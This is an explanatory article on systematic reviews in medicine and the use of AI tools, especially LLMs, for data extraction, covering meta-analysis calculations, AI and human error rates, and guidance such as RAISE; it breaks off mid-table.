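# Using AI to extract data for systematic reviews in medicine

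## What a systematic review is and where its numbers come from

A systematic review is a study that finds, appraises and summarises all the research on a question, using methods fixed in advance. In medicine, the question is usually whether a treatment works, and the research is usually a set of clinical trials, each comparing two or more groups of patients, called arms. In a step called data extraction, reviewers copy facts and results from each trial report into a standard table. If the trials are similar enough, reviewers then do a meta-analysis, which combines the results statistically into a single estimate.

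People have long copied these numbers from trial reports by hand. Some review teams now give part of this work to a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions about a document. A reviewer can give the LLM a trial report and ask how many patients died in each arm. The LLM generates its answer piece by piece, using the report and patterns learned from its training data, so a fluent answer can still contain a wrong number.

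Systematic reviews are part of evidence-based medicine, the principle that doctors should use all the relevant evidence when they make a clinical decision. *Systematic review automation technologies* (2014) describes reviews as an invention to make that possible. A single trial is a poor guide because of bias and imprecision. Cochrane, an international network of researchers known for its review standards, distinguishes between the two. If researchers repeated a biased trial many times, the average result would still be wrong. Imprecision means that results scatter by chance around the right answer, and at ordinary trial sizes the scatter is large. For example, suppose a treatment lowers the risk of death from 20% to 15%. If researchers ran many trials with 100 patients per arm, more treated than untreated patients would die in roughly one trial in seven.

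Most doctors follow guidelines rather than read reviews for every decision. Most clinical guidelines, whether for blood pressure targets or childhood vaccination schedules, trace back to a systematic review (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026, *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*). Regulators and insurers use reviews too. A review behind a licensing or coverage decision may have to withstand legal examination (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024, *Starting a review*, in the Cochrane Handbook).

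### From question to published review

A systematic review starts with a question in a standard form that specifies a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome (PICO). An example is "Does this drug, compared with placebo, reduce deaths within 12 months in adults with heart failure?" Before collecting results, the team writes a protocol that fixes the eligibility criteria, the outcomes and the planned analyses. The protocol comes first because reviewers who already know which trials came out well could unintentionally choose criteria that favour those trials. Cochrane recommends that teams also register the protocol on PROSPERO, a public register of planned reviews (Cumpston and Flemyng, 2024, *Planning a Cochrane Review*).

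Reviewers next search bibliographic databases, ideally with help from an information specialist. They then screen the titles and abstracts, discard what is plainly irrelevant, and get the full text of the rest to make the final selection. Most of the records a search finds are excluded. *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews* (Borah, Brown and colleagues, 2017) examined 195 publications from completed reviews in the PROSPERO register. The searches had found between 27 and 92,020 records. On average, 2.94% of the records ended up in the review, but a few searches with unusually high yields raise that average; the median was 0.93%.

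Reviewers extract data from the included studies into a table of descriptive facts (who the patients were, what dose they took, how long follow-up lasted) and results. Cochrane expects at least two people to do this independently, which is sensible given that about 15% of extracted items contain some error, most of them minor. The team also judges each study's risk of bias, meaning how far flaws in its design or conduct may have distorted its result. For example, a trial is at risk if the doctors enrolling patients could foresee who would get the treatment.

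Then the team pools the results, if pooling makes sense, and grades the certainty of the evidence. The usual system is GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation. It has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. As Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, set out, reviewers consider five domains that can lower the grade:

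- risk of bias in the studies;
- inconsistency between their results;
- indirectness, where the studies tested somewhat different patients or treatments from those in the question;
- imprecision;
- publication bias, where studies with unwelcome results never reached print.

Reviewers judge inconsistency and imprecision largely from the pooled numbers, so the grade also depends on extraction. The GRADE Working Group's *GRADE Handbook* covers how to get from graded evidence to a recommendation. A newer GRADE Book has been replacing it since 2024.

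Two teams can get different answers even when the methods are fixed in advance. Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, repeated ten published reviews. Two information specialists reran 43 searches. One got a record count more than 10% different from the original in 25 searches, and the other did in 21. Two other researchers, who had not seen the published results, redid the full-text selection, the extraction and the calculations. In eight of the ten reviews, the pooled estimate or the width of its confidence interval differed from the published figure by more than 10%. Five reviews still differed by that much after the researchers had traced and settled the discrepancies. The direction or statistical significance of the result, which might alter a conclusion, changed in one review at first and in none at the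 end. This is fairly reassuring, but the sample was small and included only reviews that reported their searches and data unusually fully.

### How long it takes

Borah and colleagues found that reviews took a mean of 67.3 weeks from registered start to publication, with a range of 6 to 186 weeks, and typically had five authors. The true time is probably longer, since teams do some of the early work before they register. Authors also tend to underestimate how long a review will take. *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review* (2025) covers reviews of animal studies. Their authors expected to finish in a median of 6.8 months, but took 11.5 months to submit the paper and 16.2 to see it published.

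Hours of labour are harder to estimate. Nussbaumer-Streit, Ellen and colleagues (2021), in *Resource use during systematic review production varies widely*, found 34 studies of the subject, only three of which covered a review from beginning to end. One simulation estimated a mean of 881 person-hours, ranging from 243 to 1,752 depending on the review's scope, with roughly half the total spent on selecting studies and extracting data. Another estimated 1,312 hours, with the largest share spent on administration and planning. Both simulations used surveys or published estimates rather than recorded hours. The one team that tracked its hours finished in 61 with the help of automation tools, but its review included only eight publications. Borah and colleagues cite time logs from specialists at a private company, whose 37 reviews took a median of 1,110 hours. A review can cost more than $100,000,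 according to estimates cited in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* (2026).

A slow review can be out of date by the time doctors read it. *The effect of machine learning tools for evidence synthesis on resource use* (Muller, Berg and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that about a quarter of reviews are outdated within two years of publication, and that half of the reviews of the antiviral drug remdesivir during the COVID-19 pandemic were outdated on the day they appeared. Cochrane reviewers therefore update their reviews when needed, which means searching, screening and extracting data again.

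It is unclear whether the machine-learning tools that came before LLMs shortened whole reviews. Rose, Meneses-Echavez and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Improve Evidence Synthesis Production Efficiency*, compared 39 reviews at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health. Reviews that used the tools as recommended took 667 person-hours on average, against 291 for reviews that used none. The reviews without tools may have been easier, and after adjustment the ratio of person-hours had a confidence interval from 0.36 to 37.95, which is consistent with either a large saving or a very large increase. The teams used the tools mainly to rank and sort search results. None of the 39 reviews automated data extraction, so the comparison doesn't show whether automating that step saves time.

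### What reviewers take from each trial

For an outcome with two possible values, such as dead or alive, reviewers need four numbers from a two-arm trial: the number of patients who had the event and the total number of patients in each arm. Suppose 15 of 100 patients died in the treatment arm and 20 of 100 in the control arm. The risks are 0.15 and 0.20, and the risk ratio is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75, so treated patients had three-quarters of the control patients' risk. A risk ratio of 1 would mean no difference in risk.

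The same four numbers give other effect measures. The risk difference is −0.05, or five fewer deaths per 100 patients. The odds ratio compares the ratio of deaths to survivors in each arm, and is (15/85) / (20/80) = 0.71. It is further from 1 than the risk ratio, and the two differ more as events become more common. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) warn in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* that authors quite often misread an odds ratio as a risk ratio, which exaggerates the effect.

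An estimate also needs a measure of its uncertainty. For ratios, statisticians work this out on a logarithmic scale, because the ordinary scale is lopsided: a halving (0.5) and a doubling (2) ought to cancel, yet their plain average is 1.25. Their logarithms, −0.69 and 0.69, do average to zero, the logarithm of 1. For the trial above:

- log risk ratio = ln(0.75) = −0.288
- standard error = √(1/15 − 1/100 + 1/20 − 1/100) = 0.311
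- 95% confidence interval on the log scale = −0.288 ± 1.96 × 0.311, or −0.897 to 0.322
- converted back to ordinary ratios = 0.41 to 1.38

The result is consistent with a treatment that cuts the risk of death by more than half and with one that raises it by more than a third, so the trial alone can't show whether the treatment helps or harms. The two largest terms in the formula are 1/15 and 1/20, the reciprocals of the death counts, so the uncertainty depends far more on the number of deaths than on the totals. If one arm has no deaths, the formula requires dividing by zero, so reviewers usually add 0.5 to each cell of the table to get an estimate.

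For a measured outcome such as blood pressure, reviewers need six numbers: the mean, the standard deviation and the number of patients measured in each arm. The standard deviation is the spread of the individual patients' values. If the treated arm ends with a mean systolic pressure of 138 and the control arm with 143, each with 50 patients and a standard deviation of 15, the mean difference is −5. Its standard error is √(15²/50 + 15²/50) = 3, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −10.9 to 0.9. When trials measure the same thing on different scales, as often happens with depression, reviewers divide each difference by the standard deviation and pool the resulting standardised mean differences. In this example, the standardised mean difference would be about −0.33. Some reports omit the standard deviation, so reviewers may have to derive it from other statistics.

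Survival times are harder to summarize as counts or means, so reviewers usually extract a hazard ratio and its confidence interval. The hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in the two arms.

### Pooling the trials

Once every trial has an effect estimate and a standard error (SE), the most common method of pooling takes three lines:

- weight of each trial = 1 / SE²
- pooled estimate = sum of (weight × estimate) / sum of weights
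- standard error of the pooled estimate = 1 / √(sum of weights)

The squared standard error is the variance, hence the name inverse-variance method. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, note that these weights make the pooled estimate as precise as possible. Here is the small trial from above beside a larger one:

| | Trial A | Trial B |
|---|---|---|
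| Deaths, treatment arm | 15 of 100 | 72 of 400 |
| Deaths, control arm | 20 of 100 | 80 of 400 |
| Risk ratio | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Log risk ratio | −0.288 | −0.105 |
| Standard error | 0.311 | 0.146 |
| Weight | 10.3 | 46.8 |
| Share of total weight | 18% | 82% |

The pooled log risk ratio is (10.3 × −0.288 + 46.8 × −0.105) / 57.1 = −0.138, which converts to a risk ratio of 0.87. The standard error of the log risk ratio is 1 / √57.1 = 0.132, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.13 for the risk ratio. The pooled risk ratio is close to Trial B's because Trial B has about four-fifths of the weight.

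Two trials still leave the question open. Suppose instead that five trials had each found 15 deaths among 100 treated patients and 20 among 100 controls. Each trial alone would be inconclusive. Pooling them leaves the risk ratio at 0.75 but shrinks the standard error to 0.311 / √5 = 0.139, and the confidence interval becomes 0.57 to 0.98. The interval now narrowly excludes 1, so the reviewers can report fewer deaths with treatment.

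Reviews normally present these results as a forest plot, a chart with one row per trial. In each row, a block marks the trial's estimate and a horizontal line marks its confidence interval. Trials with more weight have larger blocks, and a diamond at the bottom shows the pooled result. When deaths are few, Deeks and colleagues prefer the Mantel-Haenszel method, a different weighting scheme that works better with sparse data and uses the same extracted counts.

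### When the trials disagree

The calculation above is a fixed-effect analysis. Its confidence interval normally rests on the assumption that every trial estimates the same true effect and that results differ only by chance. This is often implausible because, for example, one trial enrolled older patients and another used a higher dose. Variation beyond what chance would produce is called heterogeneity. Reviewers test for it with a chi-squared test and describe its extent with I², the percentage of the variability between estimates that comes from heterogeneity rather than chance. In one five-trial example from Deeks and colleagues, the test gives P = 0.043 and I² is 59.8%, which their rough guide would class as moderate or substantial. They warn against fixed cut-offs because both measures are very uncertain when there are few trials.

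A random-effects model assumes that the true effect varies between trials, usually following a normal distribution around an average, and estimates the variance of that distribution, Tau². Each trial's weight then becomes 1 / (SE² + Tau²). Suppose Trials A and B belonged to a larger set in which Tau² was 0.04. If we pool only those two with the new weights, Trial A's share rises from 18% to 31%, the risk ratio shifts from 0.87 to 0.85, and the interval widens to 0.57 to 1.27. Small trials always gain relative weight this way, which is a problem if their results are systematically more favorable than those of large trials, for instance because journals never published the small trials with disappointing results.

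The random-effects interval describes uncertainty about the average effect, but readers often mistake it for the range of effects across settings. To show that range, reviewers can add a prediction interval, which also accounts for Tau². With Tau² at 0.04 and an average risk ratio of 0.75, the true ratios in 95% of settings would run from about 0.51 to 1.11, even before allowing for uncertainty about the average. Ratios above 1 mean that a treatment that helps on average could still do harm in some settings.

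With only two or three trials, the model is unreliable because a spread is hard to estimate from so few results. Deeks and colleagues give an example of three trials that each point to a benefit. One standard method produces a confidence interval that includes only benefit, while another produces one that runs from large benefit to large harm. They consider the first interval probably too narrow and the second probably too wide. Their list of responses to heterogeneity starts with checking the data for extraction and entry errors.

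## Deciding which steps to give to AI and under what rules

A review team can use AI at every stage from the search to the final draft. It matters both how well a tool does a step and what happens to its mistakes. Some mistakes take a reviewer only a few minutes to fix because the next step exposes them, while others enter the pooled estimate unnoticed.

### What AI can do at each step, and what its errors cost

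A database search is a long query that joins synonyms for the patients and the treatment with AND and OR. LLMs can suggest synonyms and translate the query into another database's syntax, and an information specialist can check both line by line. LLMs have done badly when given the whole search task. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton and colleagues, 2025) found three studies that tested generative AI on search tasks. The tools found between 4% and 32% of the relevant studies that people had found. In the one study that measured time, the AI tools took 5 to 57 minutes and the human searchers took 644. The tests date from January 2025 or earlier, and much stronger models have come out since, so the percentages are probably out of date. Caution is still warranted because screeners never see a trial that the search misses, unless it is found by a separate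 route, such as the reference lists of the included trials.

Some AI products turn a question into a finished research report. *Evaluating new LLM based tools*, from the EPPI-Centre research group at University College London, lists three weaknesses in one such product: it searches only part of the evidence, doesn't appraise the studies, and mixes trial reports with systematic reviews. Mixing them means the same trial can count twice.

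In screening, discarding an eligible trial is a worse error than keeping an irrelevant record, because a reviewer will reject the irrelevant record on reading the full text, but probably nobody will look at the discarded trial again. According to *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* (2026), AI-assisted screening generally keeps 87.8% to 95.8% of the eligible records and discards 44.2% to 80.9% of the ineligible ones. If a search returns 5,000 records, 50 of them eligible, which is close to the median yield that Borah and colleagues found, a tool at the low end of both ranges would lose six eligible trials and leave people about 2,760 irrelevant records to read. At the high end, it would lose two and leave about 950. A team that can't accept any loss can use the tool only to rank the records, so that people first read those most likely to be eligible but still read them all.

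A person who screens abstracts alone wrongly excludes an estimated 13% of relevant studies, a figure cited in *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). The statement suggests using AI as a second screener in rapid reviews, which cut some steps to finish sooner. If the AI missed 10% of relevant studies, and its misses were independent of the person's, only 1.3% would be missed by both. The real figure would be higher, because a vague abstract can mislead both.

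Extraction errors are harder to catch because the next step is a calculation, which runs whether or not the numbers are right. An absurd value may stand out in the forest plot, but a count of 12 deaths won't if the trial report has 15. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* mentions AI tools that left out outcomes or invented values, and warns that such errors can reach the pooled result undetected. In the five extraction studies that Clark and colleagues found, the tools got between 4% and 31% of the items wrong. They did well on publication years and participant numbers but worse on outcomes, which matter most in a meta-analysis.

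Judging risk of bias takes more interpretation. Clark and colleagues report AI error rates of 10% to 15% for randomised trials and 40% to 56% for observational studies, where researchers compare patients without assigning their treatments. An "error" is a disagreement with human reviewers, who often disagree with each other. An overly lenient judgement can raise the certainty grade of the whole result, and reviewers don't routinely recheck it later. Readers can at least challenge it if the review gives the reason for each judgement.

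Pooling doesn't need an LLM, because ordinary statistical software applies the formulas exactly and gives the same answer every time. An LLM can write the code, and coding mistakes are relatively easy to find because anyone with the extracted table can rerun the analysis. An LLM asked to read the trial reports and state the overall finding is summarising them, and as Thomas and Hair write in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, "Summarisation is not synthesis". Synthesis includes deciding whether the trials are similar enough to combine and testing whether the result survives other reasonable choices.

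More people see the output of drafting than of any other step. Co-authors, editors and peer reviewers all read the text, so they tend to catch clumsy or false sentences. A subtle change is more dangerous, such as "may reduce deaths" becoming "reduces deaths" in the abstract, the only part many doctors read.

### Why screening came before extraction

According to *Accelerating the pace and accuracy of systematic reviews using AI*, machine learning for study selection goes back to 2006, when researchers proposed using neural networks. Screening suits machine learning well because it is one yes-or-no decision repeated thousands of times, and every finished review provides thousands of past decisions for a program to learn from. Part of the decision is also the same across reviews. Cochrane's RCT Classifier estimates only whether a record describes a randomised controlled trial, so the same program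 can be used for every review that includes only those trials.

Extraction calls for many kinds of answer, such as a country, a count, a dosing schedule, a standard deviation that the report gives only indirectly, or a choice between the results at 6 and 12 months. A program trained to find sample sizes can't find doses, so older methods needed new training examples for each data item. With an LLM, a reviewer can describe the item in words instead. Testing is still laborious because, as Thomas and Hair point out, a reference standard for extraction takes a long time to build and people often have to judge how serious each error is.

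The research reflects this difference. Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis*, collected 222 studies of AI tools published between January 2021 and April 2025. Of these, 137 covered title and abstract screening and 58 extraction. Only nine reported how much time or work the tool saved, and none compared the older machine-learning tools with LLMs.

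### How much reviewers use the tools, and why they give them up

*Systematic review automation tools improve efficiency* (Scott, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 253 people who produce reviews, guidelines or health technology assessments. Of these, 89% had used an automation tool, most often for screening. This figure doesn't measure AI use, because the popular tools included RevMan, Cochrane's software for writing reviews and running meta-analyses, which doesn't depend on AI. Four in five respondents said that tools saved time, and 54% said they increased accuracy.

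Many respondents had also abandoned a tool, including Rayyan (19%) and Covidence (15%), both web platforms for screening, and DistillerSR (14%). Popular tools tend to top such a list because more people have tried them. The most common barrier to adoption was lack of knowledge (51%), and 72% had taught themselves to use the tools. In an earlier survey, *Usage of automation tools in systematic reviews*, respondents complained of licensing, a steep learning curve, poor support and tools that didn't fit the way they worked.

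Published reviews show much less use. Scotti, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, examined 2,271 reviews that Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration and *Environmental Evidence* published between 2017 and 2024. Only 121, about 5%, explicitly reported using machine learning. The yearly share rose from zero in 2017 to 13% in 2023 and was 12% in 2024. Of the 121 reviews, 115 used machine learning for screening and only one used it for extraction. The extraction was done with RobotReviewer, a program that finds trial characteristics and assesses bias. RobotReviewer misclassified two studies as randomised trials, the extracted data were not fully usable, and the team assessed bias by hand.

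Some reviews in this sample also report why the team dropped a tool. Four teams had planned to use a Cochrane screening workflow that includes the RCT Classifier, but their searches returned too few records to make it worthwhile. Another team stopped using a ranking function because it didn't produce the results they expected. One team found Covidence's extraction forms, which don't use machine learning, too slow and went back to a spreadsheet.

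Systematic reviewers have used LLMs mainly as writing aids. Bastounis, Lagojda and colleagues (2026), in *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews*, studied 188 reviews whose authors formally stated that they had used AI or other automation tools. In 92% of these reviews, the authors reported using the tools only for writing, such as proofreading. This sample can't show how many authors use AI without disclosing it. The search also ended in May 2025, and the use of AI for extraction may have grown a good deal since.

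### Degrees of automation

A review team can give a step to AI in several ways. In the most limited, AI highlights the table that probably holds the number, and a reviewer reads the table and enters the value. AI can also fill in the data table while a person verifies each entry against the trial report. In dual extraction, AI can replace one of the two people. The other person extracts everything without seeing the AI's answers, and the team then settles any differences. Finally, AI can extract the data alone.

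Suppose a review needs 1,000 values, and AI and people each get 5% of them wrong. AI alone would leave 50 wrong values in the table. If a person verifies the AI's values and catches four out of five errors, 10 remain. If AI and a person extract separately and their errors are unrelated, they disagree on about 95 values, and both are wrong on only two or three. In practice, more errors would remain, because the two sets of errors are never quite unrelated (a confusing table can mislead both) and people sometimes settle a disagreement the wrong way. Dual extraction is still safer, but it takes more work than verification because a person has to do a full extraction instead of looking up each value.

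A team can use AI to different degrees in different parts of a review. It could let AI fill in the countries and publication dates, with spot checks, and have a person extract every outcome separately. It can also see how the tool performs before choosing. *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng and Lenkewitz) includes a training example in which a team screens studies of public health and climate change under time pressure. AI makes the decisions if the tool performs acceptably, with disagreements flagged and every decision open to audit, and otherwise only suggests them.

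### The joint position statement and RAISE

In November 2025, Cochrane and three similar organisations published a joint position on AI: the Campbell Collaboration, which covers social policy; JBI, an Australian organisation for evidence-based healthcare; and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Their authors may use AI on four conditions, which Flemyng, in *Right tool, right job* (2026), lists as follows:

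- the authors remain responsible for the review, including the decision to use AI;
- they can demonstrate that AI won't compromise the review's rigour or integrity;
- they report the use fully;
- people oversee it.

"AI" covers everything from simple rule-based programs to LLMs. Flemyng and colleagues want review authors to decide how to use AI when they write the protocol, considering who will use the review and how much error is acceptable. Under their statement, authors must declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, including extracting a number, but generally needn't declare help with spelling or grammar.

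The statement builds on a longer set of guidance called RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). More than 30 people from different organisations wrote RAISE, including nine of the statement's 13 authors, so the statement is hardly an independent endorsement of RAISE. The first version appeared in September 2024 and version 4 in March 2026 (Cochrane, 2026). RAISE now consists of three papers. One gives recommendations for reviewers, methodologists, organisations and software developers, another covers how to build and evaluate tools, and the third covers how to select and use them and includes a checklist for assessing a tool.

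The third paper grades uses of AI on a five-level scale, and Flemyng sets out what each grade requires. The examples below come from Thomas and Hair and from Nested Knowledge's guide, *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*. Nested Knowledge sells review software and stresses that the interpretation in the guide is its own.

| Grade | What the team must do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable for use | Disclose it and justify it briefly | Rule-based meta-analysis software |
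| Human verification | Check the outputs and report how | Formulating the question, translating a search query |
| Validation within the review | Test the tool inside the review and report how | Screening, data extraction, risk of bias |
| Exploratory and supplementary | Add it to the usual method, never replace that method, and disclose it fully | AI-run literature searches |
| Not acceptable | Don't use it | Using an LLM to pool results across studies |

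The boundaries are not always clear. Thomas and Hair place text drafting under human verification, while Nested Knowledge places general text generation under exploratory use.

Verification means that a person checks the outputs the review will use. Validation means that the team tests the tool on part of its own review, in a study within a review (SWAR). If the tool does well enough, the team can use the rest of the output without checking all of it. Extraction falls under validation, which seems to require a SWAR even if the team plans to check every value. However, Flemyng writes that users of LLM tools need to either verify or validate, and Nested Knowledge reads the rule the same way, so a team that verifies every extracted value can reasonably argue that it has complied.

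### Why every LLM tool gets "proceed with mitigations"

RAISE also has three overall verdicts on a tool: proceed, proceed with mitigations, and do not proceed. Every tool that uses an LLM currently gets "proceed with mitigations" because, according to Flemyng, LLMs are "black boxes" whose inner workings people understand poorly. A reviewer can read the rules in a rule-based program and predict where it will fail, but a team using an LLM can only observe how often it fails. The team also has good reasons to doubt that a published failure rate will hold in a new review.

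One reason is that reviewers usually don't know what text the model learned from. If that text included the published review used as the test, a high score may partly reflect memory. Flemyng and Lenkewitz compare this to two medical students, one who scores 95% after seeing a leaked exam paper and one who scores 68% honestly. *Evaluating AI performance in systematic literature reviews for HEOR*, a case study from health economics, points out that LLM output can also change between runs or when the developer updates the model. A tool that works well on drug trials may also do worse on surgical trials that report their results differently.

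Reviewers can mitigate this risk by gathering evidence from their own review, either by checking the AI's outputs or by running a study within a review (SWAR). A more accurate model would not automatically justify a better verdict, partly because reviewers still couldn't tell in advance where it would go wrong. The verdict also doesn't permit every use, since some are still graded "not acceptable".

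### Bodies that decide on funding

Reviews also go to agencies that assess whether a health system should pay for a treatment. Drug companies submit many of these reviews and have a financial interest in the result. In 2024, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) published a position statement on the use of AI in the evidence it considers. According to a King's College London library guide, the statement aims to outline what NICE expects, point to existing regulations and standards, and help committees and outside assessors critique the use of AI. *Evaluating AI performance in systematic literature reviews for HEOR* describes the statement as cautious and says it emphasises transparency, rigour and human supervision.

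Canada's Drug Agency, which advises the country's public drug plans, drew on NICE's statement for its own. The agency accepts that AI has benefits but encourages its use only where appropriate and valuable. So both agencies allow AI, but a company should expect to explain and defend its use. According to the same case study, detailed technical guidance is still scarce, including on how accurate AI has to be for each step.

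### Are the rules too slow or too loose?

The argument that the rules are too slow rests partly on their release dates. RAISE went through four versions in 18 months and still lags behind the technology. In The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*, Kristen Scotti, the librarian who led the study of 2,271 reviews, says that with many recommendations not yet out, "people are just kind of flopping around".

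A more serious complaint is the amount of work testing requires. To validate a tool, a team must extract a sample by hand, compare it with the AI's answers and judge the differences. In a review of ten trials, a useful sample might be most of the review, which would eliminate the saving. If the developer then updates the model, the team may have to start again. Teams don't have to test human methods this way, even though people also miss studies and make extraction errors. Delay also matters because slow reviews go out of date.

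Critics can argue that the rules are too loose because they set no pass mark. Flemyng acknowledges that there is no agreement on what counts as "good enough", so each team picks its own threshold, runs its own test and judges the result. The requirement for human oversight also adds little, because in Flemyng's account a team that meets the other three conditions has thereby met this one.

Compliance is also weak. PRISMA 2020, the standard checklist for reporting systematic reviews, already recommended that authors describe how they used machine learning in screening. But Scotti and colleagues found 96 reviews in which a program had discarded records that no person had read, and 57 of those reviews didn't state the rule for discarding them. These reviews appeared in journals with unusually high standards, so compliance is probably worse elsewhere. Of the 188 reviews that Bastounis and colleagues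 studied, two reported their prompts, and 58% had no registered protocol. The joint statement covers only reviews for the four organisations that signed it.

For extraction, the second complaint, that teams can set themselves an easy test, looks stronger. A team that finds validation too slow can have a person verify every value instead, and the AI will still save some typing and searching. Readers have no similar remedy for an easy test. An agreed threshold would help with both problems, because teams would know how much testing is enough and readers would know what a pass means.

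Agreeing on an accuracy standard will be difficult. Flemyng (2025), in *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*, asked 92 people how accurate AI should be, and the typical answer for data extraction was 95%. Respondents also supported AI only if its errors didn't affect a review's findings. These two conditions can conflict, because at 95% accuracy 50 of 1,000 values are wrong, and a single wrong value may be enough to change the conclusion. For this reason, CESAR, Cochrane's study of AI tools in its own review updates, sets separate limits for sensitivity and for major errors, those that could lead to a wrong conclusion.

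## How people extract data and how often they err

Flemyng's respondents typically asked for 95% accuracy from AI, which is more than people usually achieve. In two experiments with the standard methods, reviewers got about one data item in six wrong. Other studies report much higher or lower error rates, largely because they define an error differently or use a different source for the correct answers.

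### The standard procedure

Reviewers start with a data extraction form, which has a field for each data item and instructions for filling it in. They pilot the form on a few trials and rewrite any field that two people read differently. Cochrane calls piloting "highly desirable" and requires teams at least to assess the form's usability. Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) note in *Collecting data* that trials report results in many formats, and that reviewers often have to calculate the numbers the meta-analysis needs. For example, if a trial reports that 13% of 91 patients died, the reviewer enters 12 deaths.

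In dual extraction, the two extractors settle differences by rechecking the trial report. If they still can't agree, a third person usually decides. Cochrane requires dual extraction for outcome data, because a second person reduces the risk of mistakes and of one person's biases influencing which result goes into the review. For study characteristics, such as who the patients were, Cochrane calls it only "highly desirable".

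Having a second person check the first person's entries takes less work than having both extract the data independently. But the checker sees the proposed answer first, so they may accept a plausible wrong number or fail to notice that a result is missing.

When a report leaves out a number, reviewers can ask the trial's authors for it. JBI expects reviewers to state in the review protocol whether they will do this, and how they will handle missing data and trials with several publications.

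Published reviews rarely describe these steps in enough detail for a reader to judge them. In *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022) examined 201 reviews of the harms of treatments. Of these, 167 reported that two people had extracted the data, but only 66 mentioned a standard form, and six of those mentioned piloting it. None reported whether the extractors had any training.

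### Dual extraction against verification

*Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) found only six studies on the subject in a search up to December 2016. One of them, *Comparison of single versus double data extraction* (Buscemi, Vandermeer and colleagues), compared dual extraction with verification. Two pairs of reviewers extracted data from 30 trials of melatonin for sleep disorders, one pair using dual extraction and the other using verification. The researchers then compared both sets of answers with a reference standard.

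Verification produced 21.7% more errors than dual extraction in relative terms. *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the absolute error rates as 17.7% with verification and 14.5% with dual extraction, a gap of about three percentage points. Mathes and colleagues, who extracted their own data by verification, label the 21.7% figure correctly in their table but call it a "risk difference" in their text, which would mean a gap of almost 22 points. Dual extraction took 49 minutes longer on average. Neither method gave a pooled estimate significantly different from the reference standard in any of the six meta-analyses.

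A later trial, *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019), found an even smaller gap. In it, 26 pairs of people each extracted data from six articles, using each of three methods on two articles. The error rate was 15% with dual extraction, 16% with verification, and 17% with verification plus software that linked each entry to its place in the article. Dual extraction took about 66 minutes longer per article than ordinary verification. The paper concludes that dual extraction may be necessary only for complex items. Little evidence supports dual extraction, considering that Cochrane makes it mandatory.

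Experience makes little difference to error rates. Horton's study, one of the six that Mathes and colleagues found, compared reviewers with minimal, moderate and substantial experience, and the median error rate was between 24% and 28% in each group. The protocol for the 2019 trial, *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, cites a rate of about 30% for what appears to be the same study, and explains that "any small discrepancy" from the reference standard counted as an error.

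E, Saldanha and colleagues, in *Does level of experience matter when abstracting data for systematic reviews?*, examined the same question within the 2019 trial. People who had published at least three reviews made errors in 19% of items, against 21% for the rest, but they had about half the odds of an error on outcome data, which matter most. For outcomes, omissions (45%) were more common than incorrect entries (5%), so a checker who looks only at the values on the form would miss most of the errors.

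The highest error rates come from Zhu and colleagues' own trial, which Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) published under the same title. In it, 99 postgraduate students in China extracted side-effect data from published trials, four numbers from each. Working alone, the students got 35% of the numbers wrong, and 62% of the trials had at least one wrong number. After they compared answers in pairs and agreed on a final version, 22% of the numbers were still wrong, and 42% of the trials still had at least one wrong number.

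If the partners' errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on only about 12% of the numbers (0.35 × 0.35). So partners must often have made the same mistake or settled on the wrong answer. Professional reviewers would probably do better, since the students spent only about eight minutes on each trial and worked in a foreign language. Still, the results give reason to doubt that two people will catch nearly every error.

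### Errors in published reviews

Many errors remain in reviews when they are published. Jones and colleagues had a statistician check the data in reviews from one Cochrane group. Mathes and colleagues report that this check found errors in half of 42 reviews, while Xu and colleagues report 20 of 34. According to Jones and colleagues, every data-handling error changed a summary result, but none changed a review's conclusions.

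Gøtzsche and colleagues picked two trials at random from each of 27 meta-analyses that used standardised mean differences. They counted a discrepancy of more than 0.1 as an error, and 17 of the 27 meta-analyses had at least one. They then checked the pooled estimates of ten meta-analyses with errors, and seven were off by more than 0.1. A difference of that size matters because many common treatments have an effect of only 0.1 to 0.5 compared with placebo.

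Xu and colleagues did a much larger check of 201 reviews, which contained 829 meta-analyses with 10,386 trial entries of four numbers each. Four researchers checked every entry against the original publications, their supplements, the ClinicalTrials.gov registry and drug companies' websites. They counted an error if the review's numbers didn't match a source, unless the reviewers said they had obtained data from the trial's authors.

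They could not reproduce 1,762 entries, or 17.0%. At least one error appeared in 66.8% of the meta-analyses and 85.1% of the reviews. These shares are higher because a meta-analysis combines many trials and a review can contain several meta-analyses. Reviews that reported dual extraction or checking had about the same odds of an error as the others (odds ratio 0.9), but the confidence interval ran from 0.3 to 2.5, and most of the others did not report their extraction method.

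Xu and colleagues sorted the errors into five types:

| Type | Share of errors | Example |
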